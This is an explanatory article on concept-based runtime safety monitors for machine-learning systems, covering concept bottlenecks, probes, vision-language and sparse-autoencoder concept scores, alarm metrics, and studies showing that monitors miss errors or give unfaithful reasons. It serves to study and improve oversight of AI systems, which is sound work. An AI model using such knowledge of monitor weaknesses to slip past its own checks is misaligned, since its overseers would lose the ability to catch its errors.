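# Safety monitors that judge AI systems through named, human-readable concepts

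## What a concept-based safety monitor is

A runtime monitor checks an AI system during operation and can raise an alarm, block an output or hand over to a person. Engineers attach monitors to systems whose mistakes can have serious consequences and whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in advance, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, a classifier that grades X-rays or a language model that answers questions from the public. A concept-based safety monitor, or concept monitor, is a runtime monitor that first scores properties a person can name, such as "leg visible", "irregular border" or "making a threat", and then computes its alarm from those scores. The usual alternative, a black-box monitor, maps the input or the watched system's activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) directly to an alarm score, with no human-readable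 step in between.

The named step is meant to let people see why an alarm went off and correct it when it is wrong. Testing is needed to find out whether people can do this, and how many hazards the monitor misses because of the design.

Any monitor has to meet two conflicting demands. According to *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a good monitor makes a system safer without reducing its availability, meaning its ability to do its job. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe the extreme case in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, where a monitor that warns on every input makes the system safe but useless. Judging a monitor therefore requires counting both the hazards it catches and the good outputs it rejects.

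### What a monitor can watch for

"Unsafe" has at least three meanings in this literature. A monitor may look for unsafe situations, such as a car closing on a pedestrian or a chatbot reply that contains a threat. It may look for errors, where the watched system's answer is wrong. Or it may look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the system's training data.

Safety monitors have traditionally looked for unsafe situations. If engineers can specify the dangerous condition, the monitor only has to check for it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that machine-learning components often come with sample data but no such specification, so a monitor for these components has to predict from the samples whether the current input is safe. Unsafe situations and errors don't always coincide. For example, a car may misclassify an object that has no bearing on its next manoeuvre, and a language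 model may carry out a harmful request without making a mistake.

Much research has gone into out-of-distribution detection, on the assumption that a network should do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. One of their image classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, so familiar inputs can still produce errors. A network can also classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. Moderately brightening the test photographs lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would have discarded about four right answers for each wrong one.

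To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector and counted how many of the classifiers' errors it would have stopped across 27 test sets and two network designs. The detector did best on pictures of objects from classes outside the network's vocabulary, which the network cannot classify correctly. Even there it usually missed more than 7% of the errors, because those errors fell on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered. They therefore proposed judging monitors directly by how well they catch the system's errors, and called an input on which the system errs "out-of-model-scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a monitor should reject wrong predictions and accept right ones, wherever the input came from.

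*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined these approaches and tested them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It added the operational design domain, a boundary engineers set beforehand around the conditions the system is meant for. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay inside a standard approach cone. Another measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejected values that were rare in training. An error monitor stored boxes around the internal network values that had accompanied correct detections, and rejected anything outside them.

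Without monitoring, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone stopped roughly a fifth of those errors, and all of them together stopped just under half. That is about what they would achieve if each caught errors independently of the others, which supports the claim that they respond to different problems. But together they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole test set. Under strong artificial noise, the image-property monitor rejected every image, while the error monitor stopped fewer than 6% of the errors.

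The error monitor wrongly rejected only 6.6% of the clean images, against 15 to 16% for the others, but it was also the least readable. A pilot can make sense of "approach angle out of range" but not "activation vector outside box", and Dario and colleagues themselves call rules on neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety. Concept monitors are an attempt to name what a learned monitor computes.

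### From input to concepts to output

The basic design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). A concept bottleneck model applies two functions in sequence. The encoder *g* takes an input *x*, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns *k* numbers, one score per concept: *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The predictor *f* takes those *k* scores and returns the output: *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The scores are a bottleneck because *f* receives no other information about the input.

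In the knee X-ray task, the model predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and used them to grade arthritis. In a bird task, it used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to choose among 200 species. Concept accuracy measures how well *g* predicts the true concepts, and task accuracy measures how well the whole model predicts the final answer. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary end-to-end network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best bottleneck model had a higher error rate than the ordinary network (19.9% against 17.5%).

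An intervention is a person's correction of a concept score at run time, after which *f* recomputes the output. For example, a radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as an image artefact changes that one score, and the arthritis grade updates. She changes only a number inside the model, so the new grade doesn't show what would happen if the patient's knee were different. The correction takes full effect because *f* receives information about the input only through the concept scores. If a network predicts the concepts and the grade in parallel, editing a concept doesn't change the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, observe that many later models deliberately let information bypass the concepts, to recover accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

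A concept monitor uses the same chain, but its final output is an alarm instead of an arthritis grade. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that could check an object detector in a car. Suppose the detector draws a box around part of a camera image and labels it "person". The monitor examines the crop inside the box. In an example with invented numbers, *g* scores the crop 0.06 for "head", 0.11 for "arm" and 0.04 for "leg", on a scale from 0 to 1, and *f* raises an alarm if the average is below 0.3. The average is 0.07, so the alarm goes off, and anyone can see from the scores that the crop was labelled "person" although no body part scored high. A black-box monitor might return only an alarm score, such as 0.93, for the same crop.

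The difference matters most when the alarm is wrong. Someone who looks at the crop and sees a leg behind a parked van can set the leg score to 1, which raises the average to 0.39 and clears the alarm. If the monitor gave only a single score of 0.93, the same person could only overrule it outright, and an engineer reviewing the case later would have no hint of which part failed. These corrections are too slow to make while driving, but they suit a radiologist or an engineer going through logged footage.

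### Where the concept model sits

The watched system can itself be a concept bottleneck model, like the X-ray grader. Its decision then depends on the displayed scores, and correcting a score corrects the decision. The builder has to choose this architecture from the start and find training data with concept labels, so this option isn't available for most systems already in use.

An independent concept model can instead check a finished system from outside. The monitor of Keser and colleagues uses its own concept bottleneck to classify the part of the image inside each box the detector draws, and raises an alarm if its class differs from the detector's. It needs only the image and the detector's output, so it can stay in place when the manufacturer updates the detector, whereas a monitor fitted to one network's internals has to be refitted each time. However, its concept scores describe the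 image as a second model processes it, so they don't explain why the detector drew the box.

A monitor can also compute the scores from the watched system's own activations. Aviation has a reason to do this, because guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers monitoring of a model's internal "situation representation" as well as its input and output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to monitor this representation in a network that locates runway corners. They rewrote the network's activations as combinations of 512 recurring directions, with at most eight active at once. They then compared how often each direction was active in images from a flight simulator and three kinds of satellite-based imagery. They classed directions with steady rates across the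 four sources as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and the rest as style, such as one simulator's textures.

Their detector is a logistic regression on which directions are active. Its default verdict is that the network lacks what it needs, and each active direction can only push it towards acceptance. Using 34 of the 512 directions, it separated crops that contained the runway from crops with all the runway corners out of frame, with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one; 0.5 is guessing.) The test was fairly easy, since a missing runway is about as obvious a failure as a landing system can meet. Most of the directions also have only a category, not an individual name, and the published inspection shows example images for eight of them. Valentin and colleagues also call the rejected inputs "out-of-model-scope",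 but they mean that content is absent from the activations, whereas Guérin and colleagues mean that the answer is wrong.

### Counting alarms

When the goal is to detect unsafe cases, recall is the share of unsafe cases that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm. All three depend on the threshold at which the alarm sounds. AUROC summarises how well the monitor ranks cases across all thresholds, so it does not depend on choosing one. FPR95 is the share of unsafe cases that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of safe ones.

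Papers differ on which class is "positive", so the reader has to check each time. This changes the meaning of FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Valentin and colleagues treat the good case, a runway in frame, as positive, so an FPR95 of 20% would mean that the monitor misses one hazard in five. For Dario and colleagues, a true positive is a caught error, so the same 20% would mean that one good case in five triggers a false alarm while the monitor catches 95% of the errors. Precision and recall change meaning in the same way. AUROC stays the same if the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

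Rare hazards cause a bigger problem. Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unsafe and that a monitor has 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 frames there are 100 unsafe ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 safe frames, which is 999. Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are true, or about 8%. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *a* and a share *p* of unsafe cases,

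precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be true at the same recall. AUROC does not reflect this because it stays the same whether hazards make up half of the cases or a thousandth.

In the runway experiment, the network failed on a fifth of the images. The combined monitors had a recall of 48%, and 24% of their rejections were justified. If the network had failed on only 1 image in 1,000, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have left roughly one justified rejection in 800. When most alarms are false, somebody has to sort them, which is easier if each alarm comes with a reason that can be trusted.

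### Readable reasons and true reasons

Transparency can mean that an alarm comes with named reasons a person understands, or that the named properties actually drove the score. An alarm can meet the first standard without meeting the second, and nothing in the alarm would show this. For example, a "leg" score might respond to vertical edges or to pavement, but the alarm would still give "leg" as the reason.

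Within a year of the original paper on concept bottleneck models, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues studied bottlenecks added to an already trained network. They replaced the named concepts with random mixtures of the network's activations, which mean nothing by construction, and trained a predictor on them. On a 100-class image task, its accuracy was close to that of bottlenecks with the same number of named concepts. Enough random mixtures preserve the information in the activations, so a predictor can recover what it needs from them regardless of their labels.

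They then used synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which the true concepts are known. When they trained the concept scores on pictures of a visually different kind, the learned predictor still classified every test image correctly, but a fixed rule that interpreted each score according to its name got only 21% right. When the concept labels came from an automatic object detector, the fixed rule got 4% right, barely above the 3% expected from random guessing. The detector was trained on photographs that look nothing like geometric shapes on a white background, so the problem is probably less severe with ordinary images. Even so, the results show that a monitor's task accuracy is not evidence that its reasons are true.

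Concept accuracy is a better check if it is measured on the kind of data the monitor will be used on. Koh and colleagues warn that it can also mislead when the validation data contain the same chance correlations as the training data. A score that tracks its concept well may still carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as concept leakage.

What a true reason explains also depends on where the concept model sits. It explains the system's decision if the system is itself a bottleneck, but only the alarm if it comes from an outside checker. When the scores come from activations, someone must also show that the system relies on the directions in question. Valentin and colleagues estimated that 82% of their network's reliance fell on content directions. But their measure could not distinguish this network from a worse one, since a second version that they trained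 from scratch had a share of 80% despite a mean error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

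## How a monitor obtains scores for named concepts

A concept monitor needs a score for each concept on its list before it can compute an alarm. Builders get these scores in four main ways, which differ in how much human labelling they need and in whether the concepts are named before or after training.

| Source of scores | Starting material | Training step | Output | Human labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
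| Human-labelled concepts | Inputs on which people have marked each concept | Train a network to predict the marks | One score per concept | Every concept on every training input |
| Vision-language model | A list of phrases and a model that relates images to text | None, or train a smaller network to copy its scores | A similarity or a yes/no answer per phrase | None for training, some for setting thresholds |
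| Concept vector or probe | A finished network, plus examples with and without the concept | Fit one direction in the network's activations | How far an input lies along that direction | Around a hundred examples per concept |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A finished network and many unlabelled inputs | Train the autoencoder, then name its features | How strongly each feature is active | None for training, but people should check the names |

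### Human-labelled concepts

The most direct method is to have people mark every concept in the training data. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded on ten findings each, or about 364,000 gradings. Their bird data had 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, or 1.3 million yes/no labels. The bird labels were so noisy that the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A network trained on such labels can score well by predicting what a species usually looks like, but a monitor has to judge what is visible in the current image.

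With the labels in hand, the builder can train the encoder *g* and the predictor *f* in three ways. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the human labels from the input, and *f* learns to predict the final answer from the same human labels. The two parts meet only in use, when *f* receives *g*'s imperfect scores for the first time. In sequential training, *g* learns as before, and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores, so it can adapt to *g*'s typical mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

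*L*<sub>Y</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> *L*<sub>C</sub>(*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*), *c*<sub>j</sub>).

Here *L*<sub>Y</sub> measures the error in the final answer *y*, *L*<sub>C</sub> measures the error in each concept label *c*<sub>j</sub>, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and training no longer pushes its concept scores to match their names.

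Joint training produced the bird model with the 19.9% error, while independent and sequential training gave errors of 24.0% and 24.3%. On the X-rays, joint and sequential training tied, and independent training had about 4% higher error. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted findings with the true ones, the independent model became the most accurate, because its predictor had learned from true values. In a joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01, the same replacement slightly increased the error. A monitor trained that way could therefore become less accurate after an operator corrected every score. Independent training is also one remedy for concept leakage, since the predictor *f* never learns to use anything beyond the true labels.

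Sinha and Zhang (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that full labelling gives the most control over what a model learns, but its cost limits how far it can scale. That cost varies by field. A radiologist already examining an X-ray can record ten findings with little extra work. The labels can also reduce the number of images needed. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

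### Phrases scored by a vision-language model

A vision-language model has learned from images and text together, so it can estimate how well an image fits a phrase it has no specific training for. The model most used for this is CLIP, which has one encoder for images, *E*<sub>X</sub>, and one for text, *E*<sub>T</sub>. Both return vectors in the same space. The score for phrase *t*<sub>j</sub> is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

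*s*<sub>j</sub> = *E*<sub>X</sub>(*x*) · *E*<sub>T</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>) / (‖*E*<sub>X</sub>(*x*)‖ ‖*E*<sub>T</sub>(*t*<sub>j</sub>)‖).

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions instead of several hundred. A camera crop has the vector (3, 4), the phrase "a leg" has (4, 3), and "a wheel" has (5, 0). Each vector has length 5, so the score for "a leg" is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and the score for "a wheel" is 15/25 = 0.60.

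The 0.60 is useful only for ranking images and phrases against each other. It is not a 60% chance that the crop shows a wheel, so someone has to choose the score above which a concept counts as present. To compare CLIP with human labels, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained a small classifier for each concept on CLIP's image vectors. So a method that needs no concept labels for training may still need some before a monitor can act on its scores.

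A monitor can run CLIP on every input, which takes computing time, or the builder can run CLIP once over the training images and train a smaller network to reproduce its scores. Some builders ask for yes/no answers instead of similarities. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, also draws a box around whatever it finds, which helps to filter out bad matches. Debole and colleagues put yes/no questions to LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. Their prompt first gave the image's class, so the model could sometimes have inferred a concept from the class without finding it in the picture.

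A language model can also write the phrases. Several published systems asked the model which properties distinguish one bird species from another, and got between 370 and more than 2,000 phrases, compared with the 112 attributes that people had chosen. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among them. The similarity formula returns a number even for a cry, which no photograph can show.

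### Concept vectors in a finished network

To read a concept from the watched system's own activations, most methods look for a direction in them, with a weight for each neuron, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) explain in their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. The simplest such direction is a difference of means. The builder feeds the network some images with the concept and some without it, averages the activations of each group to get μ⁺ and μ⁻, and subtracts:

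*v* = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The monitor scales *v* to length 1 and computes the score of a new input with activations *z* as *v* · *z*. It counts the concept as present if the score exceeds a threshold halfway between the two groups, *t* = ½(*v* · μ⁺ + *v* · μ⁻).

Suppose a network has two neurons. Two crops with a leg produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two without a leg produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is (3, 4), which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The means score 7 and 2 along this direction, so the threshold is their midpoint, 4.5. A new crop with activations (6, 2) scores 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2, which is above the threshold, so the monitor reports a leg.

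A probe is a small classifier that learns its direction from the same kind of examples, usually by logistic regression. Either method needs a modest amount of labelling and does not change the monitored network.

The drawback is that the network may not represent the concept in a form that a single direction can capture. Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to ordinary networks trained on the birds and X-rays. On the birds, the probes reached an average F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.77, against 0.92 for networks trained on the concepts from the start. On the X-rays, the correlation between predicted and true findings was 0.72 for the probes, against 0.84 for the concept-trained networks. Correcting a score also has less effect. It can change the monitor's alarm, but it doesn't change the watched network's activations, and Koh and colleagues note that it is unclear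 how to edit those for one concept alone.

### Sparse-autoencoder features named after training

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order, finding recurring patterns first and leaving the names for later. It is needed because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual hypothesis for this: networks represent more features than they have neurons, and so spread each feature over many neurons. The autoencoder's encoder rewrites the activations *z* as a much longer list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds *z* from that list. Training minimises

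‖*z* − dec(enc(*z*))‖² + β‖enc(*z*)‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Each input then activates only a few features, and people or models try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it most.

Many features are hard to name. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), more than nine in ten of the sampled features matched no object category well enough to be named after it. Object categories were the only names available, so a feature for a texture or a part of an object would also have gone unnamed. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses the features mainly to supply concept names. Its method merges names with nearly identical meanings, has a model label each remaining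 concept as present or absent on grids of 25 images, and trains a sequential bottleneck on those labels. The final scores come from a network trained directly on the named concepts, though with machine-generated labels.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the naming problem by discarding most features before naming any. The method starts with 8,192 features and a black-box classifier, the "teacher", whose behaviour a small bottleneck has to match. In each round, it finds the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and within them the patches that the teacher uses and the bottleneck does not. It then adds to the bottleneck the feature active in those patches that best accounts for the remaining difference. On six image tasks, the final bottlenecks used between 34 features, for ten easily distinguished classes, and 447, for seven kinds of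 skin lesion. Their accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points below the teacher's.

An automated agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, then named the selected features. For each feature, it began with a written summary of the four images that activated the feature most. It could then write and run its own experiments, such as generating a picture, recolouring it and measuring whether the feature still responded, to test whether the feature depended on colour or on shape. After at most 25 rounds, it gave a label, a description and a confidence score. This would take too much computation for thousands of features but is practical for a few dozen.

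The names can still be wrong. The agent called one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seem to show a chainsaw handle. The feature responded consistently to mechanical parts with a grip, but its name was too specific. If a monitor used this feature, someone reading the alarm would look for the wrong object.

Stammer and colleagues measured whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, but left checking the features' names to future work. They recommend human review before such a bottleneck informs any consequential decision, especially in safety-critical fields. They also warn that the method selects features based on agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, such as a background that usually accompanies one class, the bottleneck will probably copy it. A reviewer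 therefore has to check both whether the name fits the feature and whether the feature should influence the decision.

### Testing whether a score matches its name

Accuracy on held-out examples, the obvious check on a concept score, can be weak evidence that the score measures the named concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on a standard image network, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly marked as containing it and trained a second probe to recognise those. The second probe's training images did not contain the object, only scenes that resembled its usual surroundings. When tested on the real object, the second probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first probe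 and 50% for guessing.

The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of what an ordinary probe detects therefore seems to be context. Visualisations of the "car" probe showed roads and vegetation, and many "building" probes responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky tends to appear there.

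To measure how much concept scores depend on the background, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues pasted random backgrounds behind the objects. The accuracy of logistic-regression probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of difference-of-means vectors from 80% to 54%. They also traced each score back to image positions and found that only 16% of the positive evidence for the probes, and 14% for the vectors, lay on the object. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a pasted background looks unnatural and can itself disturb the network, and each position in a late layer also contains information from the surrounding image.

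More varied examples helped logistic regression but not the difference of means, because one horse on a beach barely changes the average of 99 horses on grass. Probes that learned from object outlines and used the same weights at every position were the most accurate on swapped backgrounds, at 61%. They reached only 73% on ordinary photographs, so their better alignment came with lower accuracy under normal conditions.

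In the pedestrian monitor described earlier, such a fault could hide the kind of mistake the monitor is meant to catch. If the "leg" score responds to pavement, a false "person" detection on an empty pavement gets a high "leg" score and raises no alarm.

Scores from vision-language models have a different weakness, which Debole and colleagues measured by comparing the scores with reference labels on three sets of images. The sets were rendered shapes with 42 concepts (such as "red wall"), celebrity faces with 39 (such as "eyeglasses"), and bird photographs with the 112 attributes. The table gives the precision and then the recall of each model's labels, averaged over the concepts.

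| Model | Rendered shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The failure on the shapes is surprising, because these models' training data must have included words such as "red" and "cube" many times. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes differ too much from the images the models were trained on. Some of the face labels, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are subjective, so a model that disagrees with them isn't always wrong. The results on the birds show that machine labels can come close to human ones, though LLaVA may have benefited from being told the species.

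Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the machine labels. One of them, trained on CLIP similarities, predicted whether a rendered scene contained a red pill-shaped object with an F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on the true labels. But its concept scores had an average AUROC of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck trained on the true labels. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which is odd for scores trained to track a concept, so the gap between the two models is more informative than the exact figure. Debole and colleagues left larger models to future work, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably label more accurately. Their labels would still need checking against human labels on the kind of images the monitor handles.

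Another test checks which part of the image a score comes from. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which concept bottleneck models still gave a value for a concept after the part of the image containing it was covered up. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a model that marks the region belonging to each concept. It encodes a medical image as the internal code of an image generator and computes the concept scores from that code. To locate a concept, it shifts the code step by step in the direction that strengthens or weakens the concept, generating a new picture at each step. It then compares each new picture with the one generated from the original code and keeps the areas that change most in at least five comparisons. If the model marks a hair next to the lesion as the region for "irregular border", a doctor can see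 that the score is suspect.

This method needs concept labels but no hand-drawn regions. Fang and colleagues tested it on 3,611 skin images with seven melanoma-related concepts and on a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 kinds of abnormality. The concept scores had an average F1 of 63% on the skin images, matching a competing model trained on hand-marked regions. On the X-rays the average was 39%, the same as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Producing the maps therefore did not reduce concept accuracy, but many of the scores shown with them are wrong.

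There is less evidence for the maps. Fang and colleagues judged them by eye on example images, where their maps look tighter and more specific than those of the other models. They did not report a score for overlap with the correct regions, although the skin data include regions marked by hand. The maps show where the generator alters its own reconstruction of the image, so they cannot point to a small lesion that the reconstruction leaves out.

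## How concept scores become an alarm

The pedestrian monitor described earlier averages its concept scores and raises an alarm if the average is too low. Anyone can check that rule by hand, but it gives every body part the same weight and uses only one image at a time. Other monitors learn a weight for each concept, compare the concepts of competing classes, or track named quantities over time. Some monitors for language models apply Boolean conditions to activations, and some driving monitors raise an alarm when an object detector and a concept model give conflicting results.

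### Learning the weights

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) describes CONVAD, a system that inspects photographs of manufactured goods for defects. Its main part is a concept bottleneck model whose final output is an alarm. A network scores concepts such as "hole", "visible ink" and "uneven tone", and a small predictor turns the scores into a probability that the item is defective. Many concepts occur in both good and defective items, but at different rates, so the predictor has to learn how much weight to give each one.

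To explain an alarm, CONVAD ranks the concepts by their contribution to it. The contribution of concept *j* is its weight times its score:

δ<sub>j</sub> = *w*<sub>j</sub> · *ĉ*<sub>j</sub>.

The scores are raw network outputs, which are negative when a concept seems absent. In an invented example, a hazelnut scores 2.0 for "hole", 1.0 for "uneven tone" and −0.5 for "smooth shell", and the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. Multiplying each score by its weight gives contributions of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Adding a constant of −2 brings the total to 2.0, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−2</sup>) converts to a probability of 0.88. The alarm comes mostly from "hole", and the missing smooth shell adds a little.

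An inspector who sees that the "hole" is only a shadow can correct that score, and CONVAD then replaces it with the 5th percentile of the training scores, a typical value for an absent concept. If that value is −3.0, the contribution of "hole" becomes −4.5, the total drops to −5.5, and the probability falls below 1%. This arithmetic is exact only for a linear predictor, but the paper's supplement describes the predictor as a small network with eight neurons. If those neurons form a hidden layer, the effect of one concept can depend on the others, and the ranked list is an approximation.

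CONVAD can also raise an alarm through a second, "visual" branch, which learns from good items only to reproduce the concept network's internal features. Where it fails, the item probably contains something unfamiliar, and the mismatch gives a heatmap of the suspect area. This branch outputs 0 or 1, and the final score is the larger of the two branches' outputs. When the visual branch outputs 1, the alarm goes off whatever the concept scores are, so correcting them cannot clear it. The concept branch determined the result for 88 to 91% of test images.

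When its training data included real defects, the concept branch reached an AUROC of 0.97 on MVTec AD, a standard collection of industrial photographs. PatchCore, a black-box detector that learns only from good items, reached 0.99. On two other collections the concept branch scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.93 and 0.94 against 0.90, but it had the advantage of training on real defects.

Factories often have few defective items to learn from, so Stropeni and colleagues also trained CONVAD on good items and artificial defects made with an image generator. Its AUROC on MVTec AD fell to 0.81, below the other five detectors in that comparison, which scored between 0.86 and 0.97. Adding one real example of each defect type raised the AUROC to 0.87.

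The results of training without real defects also show how much keeping alarms readable can reduce detection performance. The concept branch alone had an AUROC of 0.77 and the visual branch alone had 0.90. Taking the larger of the two outputs gave 0.81, which was worse than using the visual branch alone. A learned combination of the two branches and the concept probabilities reached 0.91, but its verdict matched the concept branch's on only 77% of images, compared with 87% for the simpler rule. Because the concepts explain only the concept branch's verdict, Stropeni and colleagues kept the simpler rule despite its AUROC being 0.10 lower.

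Correcting concepts recovered much of the loss. For most types of product, detection became nearly perfect once the experimenters had corrected more than half of the concepts, although it got worse for transistors and toothbrushes. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the reference labels came from a vision-language model that had been told whether each item was defective and in what way. Replacing a score with one of these labels may give the detector part of the answer.

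### Ranking the concepts of competing classes

In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) proposed ORCA ("ordinal ranking of concept activation"), a rule for detecting CLIP's image classification errors that needs no training.

The usual baseline for this task is the maximum softmax probability. CLIP compares the image with each class name and multiplies the cosine similarity by 100 to get a score *s*<sub>c</sub>. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

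*p*<sub>c</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>).

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold. This rule is weak because softmax can turn small differences in similarity into near certainty. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP mistakes a ship for an automobile because there is a road in the picture. If the similarities were 0.27 for "automobile", 0.24 for "truck", 0.23 for "ship" and much lower for the other classes, the top three scores would be 27, 24 and 23, and softmax would give "automobile" a probability of 0.94.

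ORCA describes each class with *K* phrases instead of only its name. It ranks the phrases of all classes together by their similarity to the image and keeps the top *K*. The predicted class *ĉ* is the one with the most phrases in that list, and the confidence is its share of the list:

*g*(*x*) = |*A*<sub>top-K</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>ĉ</sub>| / *K*.

Here *A*<sub>top-K</sub> is the set of top-ranked phrases and *A*<sub>ĉ</sub> is the set of phrases for the predicted class. Suppose there are ten classes with ten phrases each, and the top ten phrases for the ship picture include five for automobile (such as "four wheels"), four for truck (such as "cargo area") and one for ship. Five of the ten match the predicted class, automobile, so the confidence is 5/10 = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the softmax score misses the error, but ORCA raises an alarm. The list also shows that the picture resembled two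 kinds of road vehicle, which could lead a reviewer to notice the road.

A second version gives higher-ranked phrases more weight, on a logarithmic scale. With *K* = 10, the first phrase counts for 0.137 and the last for 0.040. If the automobile phrases hold ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, the confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.55.

The table shows results for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) and two sets of satellite and aerial images. Each cell gives FPR95 (here the share of wrong answers that pass), then AUROC.

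| Images | Maximum softmax | ORCA, counting | ORCA, rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.7% / 0.889 | 50.5% / 0.873 | 52.7% / 0.890 |
| ImageNet | 72.9% / 0.794 | 69.2% / 0.808 | 71.7% / 0.809 |
| EuroSAT | 80.2% / 0.764 | 77.8% / 0.762 | 71.3% / 0.776 |
| RESISC45 | 80.4% / 0.779 | 86.3% / 0.777 | 76.5% / 0.782 |

Even with the better version for each set, at least half of the errors get past the monitor. On ImageNet, the counting version classifies about 630 of every 1,000 images correctly and 370 wrongly. It accepts 95% of the right answers, about 599, and 69.2% of the wrong ones, about 256. The accepted answers are therefore 70% accurate, up from 63% without a monitor.

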